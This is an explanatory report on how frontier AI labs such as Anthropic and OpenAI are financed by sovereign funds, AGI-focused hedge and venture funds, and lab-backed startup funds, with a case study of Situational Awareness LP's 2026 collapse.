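# AGI-focused venture funds and sovereign wealth investment in frontier AI labs

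## How frontier labs raise money and what investors can ask for

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Some of their investors have built private funds on the expectation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Others are governments, which invest through sovereign wealth funds and newer funds for industrial policy. Both groups have become prominent since 2024. Besides shares, a lab might give them a say in how the company is run, confidential information about it, or early use of its technology.

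### Why venture capital ran short

Most technology startups start with venture capital. A venture manager raises a fixed pool of money, spreads it over a few dozen young companies and counts on a handful of large successes to cover the losses on the rest. A manager who puts a tenth of a $1 billion pool into one company invests $100 million.

Frontier labs can now raise tens of billions of dollars or more in a single round. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a $30 billion round at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, meaning the company's value including the new money. OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion at $852 billion on 31 March, and Anthropic (2026) announced another $65 billion at $965 billion in May. A $100 million investment would make up about 0.15% of that last round.

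The price is also an obstacle. Just after Anthropic went public in November, The Information's *Why Anthropic's VC Investors Aren't Letting Go* reported that at least four venture firms stood to make at least ten times their investment. For an investor who bought at May's price to make ten times their money, Anthropic would have to be worth nearly $10 trillion, or more if it issued new shares in the meantime.

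Most of the money labs raise is for compute, the specialised chips, and time on them, needed to train and run their models. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) uses the company's final prospectus to put its contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Other figures drawn from the filings are lower. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, and *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417 billion for future compute and infrastructure leases, presumably one part of the larger sum. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Mowshowitz also gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that pace, which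 is less than the $70.7 billion due over the next twelve months.

Suppliers and large technology investors have met much of the labs' need for capital. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in the round, and the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank $30 billion each. That leaves about $12 billion from other investors, including more than $3 billion from individuals. State money was a small part of the round, since two state investors, Abu Dhabi's MGX and Singapore's Temasek, were among some two dozen institutions that contributed the remaining $9 billion or so.

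Headline totals also overstate how much new money a lab has secured. Of Amazon's $50 billion, $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Anthropic's $65 billion includes $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed. Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion from its public offering and $26 billion from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies. Zinner points out that Google's part of the private sale, about $10 billion, counted toward financing Google had already promised.

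### Four kinds of fund

In a private fund, the limited partners supply the money and the general partner decides how to invest it. A sovereign wealth fund may have no outside partners, which changes how long its managers can wait for returns.

| Type of fund | Whose money | What its managers aim at | How long they can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture fund | Endowments, foundations, pension funds, wealthy families | A few very large gains on young private companies | Commonly about ten years, after which they must return the money |
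| Hedge fund | Much the same investors, often with the manager's own money | Gains by any permitted strategy, mainly in traded securities and including bets on falling prices | Limited partners can usually withdraw at set intervals |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A state's savings or resource revenue | Long-run financial return, sometimes with national aims beside it | Decades, unless the government needs the money |
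| Industrial-policy fund | Public budgets, state banks, state companies | A domestic industry or a secure supply of some technology | As long as the policy and its budget last |

A hedge fund that buys shares in a private lab may have no market in which to sell them when its partners ask for their money back. Sovereign funds seldom have this problem. GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign funds, co-led Anthropic's February round after investing in the previous $13 billion round. It presented the repeat investment as an example of its "lifecycle investment approach" (GIC, 2026).

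Sovereign wealth funds and state-backed funds overlap in practice. Bain & Company's *The Future of Sovereign Wealth Funds* notes that terminology varies and applies the name to any state-owned investment vehicle, which could include an industrial-policy fund. A narrower definition is more useful for comparing motives, so "sovereign wealth fund" here means a state-owned fund that usually invests savings or resource revenue for return, and "state-backed fund" means any fund in which a government supplies or controls much of the money.

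The private funds are sometimes called "AGI accelerator funds", but the phrase has no settled meaning. In startup finance, an accelerator is a programme that takes small stakes in very young companies and coaches them for a few months. In arguments about AI, to accelerate is to want the technology sooner, and engineers also call an AI chip an accelerator. "AGI-focused fund" is a plainer term for an investment fund whose stated strategy rests on AGI arriving, whatever it buys. A fund that holds only chip makers and power companies can therefore qualify. A large holding in OpenAI does not by itself qualify a general venture firm or a sovereign fund. Situational Awareness LP, a hedge fund that does qualify, appears in Anthropic's list of investors for the May round, along with MGX and Temasek.

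### Equity terms

Some of the terms an investor can ask for, called equity terms, attach to the shares. The most familiar is the vote, which can differ between classes of shares in the same company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before listing, sets out several classes. Class A shares have one vote each. Class N shares, held mainly by business partners, have the same economic rights but no vote except where the law requires one. They generally convert to Class A when the holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon, with 14.6% of the stock after the listing, and Google, with 13.4%, hold Class N shares. A single Class F share gives the seven co-founders' company 50.1% of the general vote, and a separate trust elects most of the board.

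A board seat gives its holder a vote on the company's largest decisions, along with a director's legal duties to the company. A board observer attends meetings and sees the papers but has no vote, which can still be useful to an investor who mainly wants information. Information rights are weaker. They give an investor a contractual claim to a private company's accounts or other confidential information, when the company would otherwise have to disclose very little to most shareholders. An investor can hold a large stake and have almost none of these rights. Allocations' *Anthropic S-1 Cap Table*, a vendor's summary of public reporting, cites court disclosures from early 2025 that put Google's holding at roughly 14% of Anthropic, with no voting control, board seat or observer.

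Other terms govern who may buy and sell. The right to join later rounds lets investors keep their percentage as the company issues new shares. A right of first refusal lets its holder make an investment or purchase before it goes to someone else. The contract sets the trigger, which is often another shareholder's wish to sell. A lock-up bars an investor from selling for a set period. The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warned that insiders still had billions of shares locked up and that their eventual sale could lower the price.

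A passive investment is a stake taken for return, without control, a board role or special access. Whether an investment is passive matters particularly for foreign states, because US reviewers of foreign investment look at the rights that come with a stake as well as its size.

### Access terms

A $1 billion investment in Anthropic's May round bought about 0.1% of the company. Few investors can expect influence from shares alone at that price, so the other benefits they negotiate may matter more to them. These access terms include supplies of computing power, early use of new models, data centres in the investor's country, and use of the lab's models by that country's government.

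In a hypothetical deal that combines both sets of terms, a state fund pays $2 billion for non-voting shares in a lab at a post-money valuation of $100 billion, which gives it a 2% stake. The fund receives quarterly accounts, can appoint one board observer and can join later rounds. It agrees not to sell its shares for six months after any listing. On the same day, the lab signs a separate contract with the country's energy ministry, agreeing to run a large data centre there on cheap power and to give government departments each new model a month before its public release.

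A year later the lab raises $20 billion at a post-money valuation of $200 billion. The new shares make up a tenth of the company, so the fund's 2% stake would shrink to 1.8%. The fund keeps its 2% by using its right to join the round and buying 2% of the new shares for $400 million. The list of shareholders would show only a small holder without a vote. It would not show the fund's observer seat, or the data centre and early access to models, which are in a contract that the fund did not sign.

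In real deals, it can be just as hard to tell whether an investment depends on a supply contract. Anthropic's announcement of its May round also mentions new agreements for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon and five more from Google and Broadcom, a chip company. Announcing the deals together does not prove that one was a condition of the other. Some of the contracts that Anthropic later filed do tie money to supply. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a $42 billion facility under which Broadcom accepts Anthropic's interest-bearing notes in place of cash rent for chips, and financing from Google and Amazon that depends on milestones. Zinner observes that such contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, but fairly adds that having a right is not evidence that a supplier has used it to apply pressure.

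### How much states invest in AI

The most useful annual totals come from Global SWF, a data firm that tracks state investors. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) counted $278 billion in 562 investments by state-owned investors across all sectors in 2025, 43% of it from seven Gulf funds. The Star's *Sovereign funds move into tech with US$15 trillion* (2026), citing the report, put investment in "artificial intelligence and digitalisation" at $66 billion, including $12.9 billion from Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, $6 billion from the Kuwait Investment Authority and $4 billion from the Qatar Investment Authority.

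So state investors worldwide put about as much into this category in a year as Anthropic raised in one round. Even that comparison overstates their role in the labs, because the category is wide. The Standard's *US draws bulk of state owned investment in 2025*, another account of the report, mentions digital infrastructure, data centres and AI companies together. A single total cannot separate shares in a lab from spending on data centres or a stake in a chip maker, and "digitalisation" could include much that has nothing to do with frontier models. For labs alone, $66 billion is best read as an upper limit on the investment that Global SWF could see, and the actual amount was probably much lower.

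Measured growth also depends on the method. Global SWF found that investment by sovereign wealth funds, excluding public pension funds, grew by 35% in 2025 to $179.3 billion. S&P Global's *Sovereign wealth fund private market deals soar, pension fund activity slows* (2026) reports that it almost tripled, from $66.99 billion to $199.9 billion by mid-December. S&P adds up the value of the deals that sovereign funds backed, so a few very large deals can change its total substantially. The number of deals rose only from 133 to 150. The funds' own association, IFSWF, publishes a third series in *Concentration and Convergence* (2026), using a proprietary database that outsiders cannot check.

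### Three grades of evidence

Claims about particular deals vary in how much they can be trusted, so it helps to sort them by source. A claim is documented if it appears in a regulatory filing, contract or court record, announced if a party to the deal has published it, and reported if journalists attribute it to unnamed sources. Each claim is graded separately because one deal usually yields claims of several grades.

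Documented claims are the strongest, mainly because a company that misstates facts in a prospectus faces legal liability. The US regulator does not vouch for the contents. Announcements are usually reliable about what they include, but the company chooses what to include. Anthropic's two 2026 funding announcements name dozens of investors but give an individual amount only for Amazon. Neither mentions voting rights, board seats or information rights for anyone.

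Reported claims vary most in reliability. In November 2026 Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) rested on one unnamed source. Some such claims are later confirmed. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the co-founders would get stock with extra votes. Anthropic's filing then confirmed the plan and put the founders' share of the vote at 50.1%. One confirmed report is weak evidence of how often such reports are right, and those that turn out wrong are often forgotten.

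Most terms of private deals are in this third grade or are unknown. A private company can sell shares to large investors without registering the sale or publishing a prospectus, and the contracts normally bind both sides to secrecy. Special rights for one investor often go into a side letter that the other shareholders never see. The parties also have little reason to disclose the terms voluntarily. A lab would rather the next investor did not know what the last one obtained, and a state fund may not want its own public or a foreign regulator to see what it agreed to.

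When a company lists on a stock market, it must disclose some of these terms, though late and only in part. Investors' board, information and participation rights commonly end at listing, so the public may first read about them as they expire. Anthropic's registration statement came with 33 exhibits, including an investors' rights agreement. Rijo found that the company had redacted the commercial contracts to hide chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the units of capacity tied to Amazon's. US rules allow companies to redact confidential details that they judge immaterial to investors.

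## Situational Awareness LP, a hedge fund built on a forecast of AGI

Situational Awareness LP is an American hedge fund whose founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, expects AGI within a few years. He started it in 2024 to buy shares in the listed companies that AI labs depend on, and it later bought a stake in Anthropic. In July 2026 it lost about two-thirds of its value and nearly collapsed.

### From OpenAI to a fund

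Aschenbrenner graduated from Columbia University at 19 and worked for a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. Aschenbrenner said that he had only shared a brainstorming document on safety with three outside researchers, and that he was really fired for a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI denied that the memo led to his dismissal.

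Two months later Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay arguing that AI was on course for AGI and then superintelligence, and that governments and investors had barely noticed. He launched the fund at the same time. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who later went to work on AI at Meta. Aschenbrenner had never managed a fund before. According to a spokesperson, he invested almost all of his wealth in this one.

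Aschenbrenner chose a hedge fund, although a venture fund would have been the more obvious choice for someone with friends in the labs. One of the fund's investors told Goldman that Aschenbrenner thought AGI would affect the economy so much that investors could capture the gain only in the most liquid markets. In these markets, investors can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much. A hedge fund can buy billions of dollars of listed shares, bet against other companies and reverse its position within days, while a venture fund is limited to what a few private companies are willing to sell it. Banks also lend readily against listed shares, because they can sell the shares quickly if the borrower gets into financial trouble.

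### From the forecast to the shares

The investment case starts from the observation that AI models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more compute. If that continues, labs will keep buying compute because they expect each larger model to be more useful than the last. They will need more chips, memory, electricity and data centres than suppliers can quickly provide, because power plants and chip factories take years to build. Shortages raise prices, so companies that already own the scarce capacity earn unusually high profits. An investor who believes the forecast before others do can buy shares in those companies cheaply.

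The fund's holdings follow this reasoning closely. It has owned memory-chip makers (SK Hynix and SanDisk), electricity companies (the power company Vistra and the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy), and cloud companies that rent out computing (CoreWeave and Nebius). It also invested in former Bitcoin miners such as Core Scientific, which already had large sites with power connections that data centres could use.

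The fund also bet that shares of software companies, including Adobe, would fall, on the theory that AI would do much of what their products do. In such a bet, called a short sale, an investor borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. The short sales should also have given the fund some protection if technology shares fell together.

胡 (2026), in *15岁上哥大，24岁握200亿美金*, argues that the fund's holdings in memory makers, power companies and data-centre operators amounted to a single bet that technology companies would keep spending more on compute. Once investors doubted that spending, they could sell all three at once.

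Aschenbrenner has since made his forecast more aggressive. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026) summarises the 167-page letter he sent to investors on 24 November 2026. He expects AI's growing role in its own development to fit about three years of progress into 2027, with superintelligence following in 2028. He also predicts that the leading labs' combined annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, while over 400 companies in the S&P 500 may be left with limited value. $1 trillion would be about fifteen times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. The letter also changes which companies he favours. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that he expects Nvidia to lose its protection from competitors.

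### How to read the fund's 13F filings

Large investment managers in the United States must report certain holdings to the securities regulator within 45 days of the end of each quarter, on a form called a 13F. The fund's filing for 30 September 2026 lists holdings of $1.58 billion, down 92% from three months earlier (Beren, 2026, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*). The reported holdings shrank mainly because the fund sold most of its listed shares in July. The fund lost 65% that quarter, but Klotter (2026), in *13F-Filing*, mistook the drop in reported holdings for a loss of 92% of the fund's value.

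Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* uses the same filing but describes the fund as buying again. Both accounts can be right, because a 13F gives holdings on a single day. A huge sale in July and smaller purchases in August and September appear only as one net change.

The form covers shares listed in the US and some options on them. It leaves out private companies, so the September filing omits the fund's stake in Anthropic, which did not list until November. It also leaves out cash, loans, short sales and shares listed only abroad, such as those of the Japanese memory maker Kioxia. The fund had about $10 billion at the end of July. If it was still about that size in September, the filing covers less than a sixth of the fund.

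Options can make the fund's listed holdings look too large. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a 13F filing values it by the shares it covers, whatever the option cost. If a fund pays $5 each for options on a million shares that trade at $100, it can lose at most the $5 million it spent, but the filing shows $100 million. A put option, which gains when the price falls, also appears at the value of the shares, so adding up the lines counts a bet against a company as a holding in it. Options the fund has sold to others do not appear at all. Early in 2025 the fund reported about $459 million of Intel call options, as Goldman notes, and it probably paid only a fraction of that for them.

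### Returns and the collapse of July 2026

By mid-2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in six months. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) reports its returns for the next two quarters, and investor letters report the rest.

| Period | Return | Value of $100 invested at the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | +47% | $147 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | +33% | $196 |
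| Fourth quarter of 2025 | +56% | $305 |
| First half of 2026 | +439% | $1,644 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | −65% | $575 |

Someone who invested at the start of 2025 still had nearly six times their money in September 2026, while someone who invested at the end of June 2026 had lost 65%. The fund reported a gain of 88.5% for the year to September, which is accurate for people who were invested in January but badly misleading for those who joined in the summer.

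Borrowing explains much of both the gain and the loss. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the fund borrowed three to four dollars for each dollar of its own on its main bets. An investor who borrows three dollars for each dollar of their own loses 40% of their capital when share prices fall 10%. In July investors began to doubt that spending on AI would pay off, and some memory-chip stocks fell by about 30%. The banks made margin calls, demanding more collateral. Aschenbrenner sold shares to meet them, which pushed prices down further, while rivals who had worked out what he owned bet against the same shares. *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that companies such as Adobe rose as infrastructure shares fell, so the fund's bets against software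 companies did not help.

On 24 July Aschenbrenner was still telling investors that the fall was a rare chance to buy. Six days later the investment firm Citadel took over most of the fund's listed shares. These were worth about $16 billion, according to 李's *AI“神童”折戟华尔街*, which cites the Financial Times. Roytburg reports that Citadel paid more than 10% below the market price, so the discount alone cost the fund at least $1.6 billion.

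Press accounts often put the total loss at $35 billion, because the fund's assets reportedly fell from $45 billion to $10 billion. That figure seems inconsistent with the fund's 67% loss in July, which would leave $10 billion only if the fund had started the month with about $30 billion. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) puts the loss at "well over $20 billion". The $45 billion may include assets bought with borrowed money, in which case investors lost closer to $20 billion.

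Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* points out that the latest returns stop at 30 September and so exclude the renewed fall in AI shares in October. In July, Aschenbrenner had promised to hold listed shares without borrowing for the time being. If he kept that promise, the October fall cost the fund money but could not have triggered another round of margin calls on those shares.

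### The stake in Anthropic

The fund invests directly in a frontier lab as well as in the lab's suppliers. Anthropic named it as one of the significant investors in its May 2026 round but did not say how much it invested. In July, NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*, a syndicated report relying partly on unnamed sources, put the fund's whole stake at $5 billion, which would be about 0.5% of the company at the May valuation. It is not public how much of that stake the fund bought in May, or whether it has any right to information, board access or early use of models. Anthropic's prospectus would not settle the stake's size, because US companies generally have to name only their directors, executives and shareholders with more than 5%.

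The July crisis showed that a private stake can be harder to sell than listed shares. Roytburg reports that Aschenbrenner tried to sell $3.5 billion of the Anthropic holding to the venture firms Sequoia and Greenoaks, but the deal fell through. He sold the listed portfolio, which was more than four times as large, overnight.

After Anthropic listed in November, he told investors that listed shares made up about 70% of the portfolio and private companies 30%, roughly the reverse of August. Part of that change probably came from Anthropic's own move from private to listed. He also wrote that the fund would make Anthropic its largest position "by some margin" even if it were building the portfolio from scratch at the offering price of $83. On 25 November the shares traded as low as $73.85. He has said the fund may reduce the holding, though it would have to wait if it signed a lock-up.

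### Whether inside knowledge gives an edge

The case that the fund has an edge begins with the essay's forecasting record. Stephen Witt of the New Yorker, whom Varun quotes, credits Aschenbrenner with foreseeing that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget by 2027 and that software companies would struggle. Graham Duncan, who invests in the fund and advises it, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner and his research director, Carl Shulman, were already following the Chinese lab DeepSeek when its cheap and capable model frightened investors in January 2025. By Duncan's account, the two thought the reaction was excessive and bought while others sold.

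An AI governance expert told Goldman that the essay mostly repackaged what people in the labs already believed. That is a fair criticism of the essay's originality but not of the fund, because share prices may not yet reflect what people in the labs believe. Trading on a widely held technical opinion is legal, though trading on a company's confidential plans may not be. The fund has a large stake in Anthropic, and Aschenbrenner is married to Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, which inevitably raises the question of whether he had confidential information. Neither Goldman nor Roytburg reports any evidence that Balwit gave him any.

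The returns are weak evidence of skill. The holdings rose and fell together, so two years of results provide far fewer independent tests than the number of shares held. Some of the gains were also luck. Intel's shares climbed in 2025 after the US government and then Nvidia invested in the company, and neither investment follows from a forecast of AGI. Followers who copied the fund's 13F filings may also have raised the price of its holdings. A fair test would compare the fund with a basket of AI shares bought with the same amount of borrowing, but outsiders do not know how much the fund borrowed at each date.

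Even an investor with a real edge has to size bets correctly. The Free Press quotes the hedge fund manager Cliff Asness on the collapse as saying, "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly criterion gives the share of one's money to bet for the fastest long-run growth. For a bet at even odds, that share is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, so a gambler with a 60% chance of winning should stake 20% each time. If the true chance is only 55%, the right stake is 10%, and a gambler who keeps staking 20% will make roughly no money in the long run. The Decoder judged that Aschenbrenner's thesis could still be correct although his timing and leverage were not, and the arithmetic supports that distinction. Knowledge from the labs might help an investor predict where AI will be in 2028, but it is little help in predicting how far memory stocks can fall in July 2026, and lenders will not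 wait two years to see whether the forecast was right.

### Profiting from the race he forecasts

Some critics object less to the fund's bets than to Aschenbrenner making them, because he also tells governments and the public that AGI is near and that the United States must stay ahead of China. If they believe him, they are likely to spend more on AI, which benefits his fund. A former strategist in the Effective Altruism movement told Goldman that many in the movement were annoyed with him for promoting a race that "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". A former OpenAI researcher said that many people accept his arguments but disapprove of raising money on expectations of AGI, "even if the hype is justified".

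Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and friend of Aschenbrenner, calls the fund a "theory of change" because Aschenbrenner, by risking his own money, gets people in finance to listen to him when they would not listen to an essayist. The July losses make it hard to argue that he never believed the forecast. He still has a conflict of interest, because a person with nearly all their wealth in one prediction has a strong reason to discount evidence against it, and may do so honestly.

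Not all of Aschenbrenner's views favour his holdings. According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he expected in his essay that the US government would absorb the frontier labs into a national project by 2027 or 2028. That could be very good for companies that sell chips and electricity, but bad for a private shareholder in Anthropic.

How much the fund speeds up AI depends on what it buys. When it buys CoreWeave shares on the stock exchange, the money goes to whoever sold them, and CoreWeave benefits only if a higher share price makes it easier to raise money later. This was a reasonable defence of the fund in 2024, but it is weaker now because the May round put new money into Anthropic. *A $45 Billion AI Fund Just Got Liquidated Like a Crypto Trader*, published by bitfinance, reports that the fund was also an anchor investor in SK Hynix's $27 billion US listing in July. Still, even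 if the fund's whole $5 billion stake in Anthropic had come from the May round, that would have been less than 8% of the $65 billion Anthropic raised, and other investors might well have taken its place.

Aschenbrenner's influence on policy probably matters more than his capital. chanamessinger, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum when the fund was new, was nervous about it but expected most of his impact to come through his essay's effect on governments. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, made a similar point to Goldman, saying that people who want to accelerate AI will use the essay whether or not its author agrees with them. They could have done so without the fund. But the fund makes his later forecasts less trustworthy, because he now owns shares whose prices they would raise.

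## Startup funds run by AI researchers and by the labs

Aschenbrenner decided against a venture fund, but other AI researchers and engineers run them. Besides money, they offer founders expert advice, introductions or computing power. The labs back similar funds, which give startups early access to the labs' models.

### Funds with AGI in the name

AGI House comes closest to being an "AGI accelerator". The entrepreneur Rocky Yu opened it in February 2023 as a shared home for AI founders and researchers in Hillsborough, California. AGI House says it aims to accelerate "humanity's transition to AGI". It runs hackathons and dinners, houses some founders, and invests up to $1 million in a startup through its own fund. Its website lists backers including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Adam D'Angelo, an OpenAI board member, but not the amounts they contributed.

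*AGI House Ventures*, a profile by the startup investor F4 Fund, puts the fund's size at $21 million, citing a November 2024 notice to the US securities regulator. That is about 0.03% of what Anthropic raised in May 2026. Deal trackers list roughly 22 investments, mostly in companies that use AI models or sell tools to people who do. They include Cartesia, which generates synthetic voices, and Clair Health, which makes a wearable hormone monitor. The best known is the video generator Pika, whose co-founder Demi Guo lived in the house. A hormone monitor could be a good investment even if AGI never arrives, so the mission probably influences who comes to the house more than it influences what the fund invests in.

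The AGI House name is in dispute. Yu's company sued Jeremy Nixon, an AI researcher who says he started the original AGI House in a San Francisco mansion, and in December 2025 Nixon sued Yu and the company.

3C AGI Partners, a Hong Kong firm, plans to invest mainly in AI infrastructure, such as hardware and data centres. Its founder, Esther Wong, was a managing director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Bloomberg's *Hong Kong Billionaire Family Office Backs $100 Million AI Fund* (2026) reports that Wong had raised $50 million by November 2025 and hoped to reach $100 million by March. Situational Awareness LP started from much the same idea, but with far more money and mainly in listed shares. That idea depends on demand for compute continuing to grow, which could happen without AGI.

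### 224 Ventures and the fund that lasted eight hours

224 Ventures has closer ties to frontier research than either of these funds. Its partners are Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist; Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the technical work on Google's Gemini models; and Shaun Johnson, an investor who runs the firm. According to The Next Web's *Yann LeCun’s second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M*, most of its limited partners are individuals who work in AI, including researchers at frontier labs. The University of Illinois is the anchor investor.

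The firm announced more than $100 million in assets, but its main fund had raised only about $30 million of its $81 million target. The firm had invested another $60 million or more through special-purpose vehicles, companies that typically hold a single investment each. Investors in such a vehicle usually know what they are buying, so the $30 million is a better measure of how much investors had trusted the partners to choose investments for them.

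224 Ventures invests $1 million to $5 million at a time in startups valued below $100 million. It does not lead rounds, so it will mostly accept terms the lead investor has negotiated. It offers founders contact with people who build AI, and those people may also hear before most venture firms do that a colleague is about to start a company. Their involvement could be awkward for their employers, since a lab researcher who invests in 224 can profit when a startup it backs hires colleagues away or competes with the lab.

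The partners have their own conflicts of interest. LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which raised $1 billion in March 2026, and Vinyals left Google on the day of the announcement to co-found Discovery Loop, a startup that aims to automate science and engineering. The three partners have agreed to invest only through 224, vote on deals together and split profits equally. Those rules should stop partners from keeping the best deals for themselves, but they do not cover what LeCun should do if a competitor of AMI Labs seeks funding from 224.

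Sifted's *Yann LeCun launched a new VC fund — then quit. What happened?* (2026) reports that a firm called Extelligence Invest named LeCun as a partner on Friday 10 July. The firm cancelled its new fund that evening, according to The Next Web's *Yann LeCun’s new VC fund lasted eight hours. Then it vanished*, saying it had only recently learned of LeCun's "existing exclusive relationships with other funds". LeCun's spokesperson said he had withdrawn.

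Nobody has named those other funds. If LeCun had accepted 224's exclusivity rule by July, that would explain the conflict, but this is a guess. The preparation also looks careless. A version of Extelligence Invest's website still listed LeCun as chief AI scientist at Meta, a job he had left. It also called the firm "fully registered" with the US securities regulator as an exempt reporting adviser, a category for managers who file some reports but are exempt from registration. The journalist Chris O'Brien looked for the firm's filing and could not find one.

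### AMP joins capital to compute

AMP PBC, one of the investors in Anthropic's May 2026 round, combines capital with compute. Its founder, Anjney Midha, had been a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, where he helped startups get scarce AI chips. Roof reported in *Andreessen Horowitz General Partner Midha to Establish Compute Firm* that Midha planned to "provide compute and capital to frontier AI teams". PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests.

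Sources' *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash* describes AMP's two businesses. A venture arm invests in young labs, and a "grid" gathers computing capacity from data-centre operators and provides it to those labs at cost. AMP sells any excess capacity at "a modest profit" and owns no data centres or chips.

The saving is supposed to come from labs sharing chips. Midha estimates that 30% to 40% of the computing power inside independent labs is idle. If two labs each rent 1,000 chips and use 650 on average, they could in principle do the same work with a shared pool of 1,300, but only if they are busy at different times. Training runs can occupy chips for weeks, so the labs' busiest periods may well overlap.

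Sharing also gives small labs more bargaining power. Liam Fedus, chief executive of the scientific-discovery startup Periodic Labs, says in The Star's *Startup raises US$1.3bil for an AI ‘grid’* (2026) that startups that pool their demand can have a "far more serious conversation" with suppliers. Members contribute money, or perhaps other resources such as training data or the models they build, in return for compute.

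AMP's *Key Facts and Figures* (2026) lists $1.3 billion in commitments, 200 megawatts of capacity due by the end of 2026, and a target of 1.9 gigawatts over five years. The 200 megawatts would equal 4% of the capacity in Anthropic's largest agreement with Amazon that spring. Midha told Sources that the venture arm alone had "billions of dollars" in commitments, which is hard to reconcile with $1.3 billion for the whole project.

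AMP calls the $1.3 billion "private capital" and names venture firms among its partners. F4 Fund's *AMP PBC*, citing The Information, reports that pension funds and sovereign funds also committed money. If so, some state money may be reaching AI labs through AMP, and the labs' investor lists would show only AMP's name.

The two businesses overlap closely at Periodic Labs. Midha helped start the company and works there three days a week. The company gets compute from the grid, and AMP reportedly led its round of more than $500 million in May 2026. A founder in that position depends on the same person for money, chips and advice, which makes each easier to get but would make a falling-out much more damaging.

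The Anthropic investment looks more conventional. Anthropic listed AMP with the round's financial investors, and separately named the chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix as infrastructure partners. Anthropic is also not on AMP's list of founding grid members. It is an odd choice of investment given Midha's complaint that the "wealthiest and most powerful companies are hoarding the infrastructure", but AMP reinvests its profits in compute, so a gain on Anthropic shares could pay for chips that smaller labs use.

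### What the labs' own funds offer

According to Google's *Helping startups build what’s next with the AI Futures Fund*, startups get early access to some Google DeepMind models, help from Google's researchers, engineers and marketing specialists, and credits for Google's cloud. Only selected startups can ask for equity investment. The fund, which Google Labs' *AI Futures Fund* describes as an "internal project of Google LLC", is therefore partly a support programme. Early participants included Toonsutra, an Indian comics app that uses Gemini for translation, and Viggle, which makes memes.

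The venture firm Menlo Ventures and Anthropic launched the Anthology Fund in 2024. Menlo invests and advises, while Anthropic provides technology and expertise. Menlo Ventures' *Powering AI Innovation* describes a $100 million fund that offers startups access to Anthropic's models, $25,000 in credits and regular contact with Anthropic's team. Anthropic also lists access to its research among the benefits. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched a $100 million investment fund for AI startups* reports that investments start at $100,000 and that Menlo expects to support companies for seven to ten years.

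VCBeast's directory entry *OpenAI Startup Fund* lists $175 million for the first fund and $400 million for a second, which had raised its full amount by August 2026. Microsoft and other OpenAI partners supplied the capital, and OpenAI put in none. The fund's Converge programme offers investment, technical support and early access to models.

| | Google AI Futures Fund | OpenAI Startup Fund | Anthology Fund |
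|---|---|---|---|
| Who invests | Google | Microsoft and other partners of OpenAI | Menlo Ventures |
| Size | Google gives no total | $175 million, then $400 million | $100 million |
| Investment per startup | Decided case by case | About $1 million to $25 million | From $100,000 |
| Early or special access | Selected Google DeepMind models | Early models through Converge | Anthropic's products and research |
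| Other help | Google staff and cloud credits | Technical support | Anthropic staff and $25,000 in credits |

In all three, the lab gives access to its startups, rather than to its own shareholders. If a startup takes an investment, it gives up some of its own shares.

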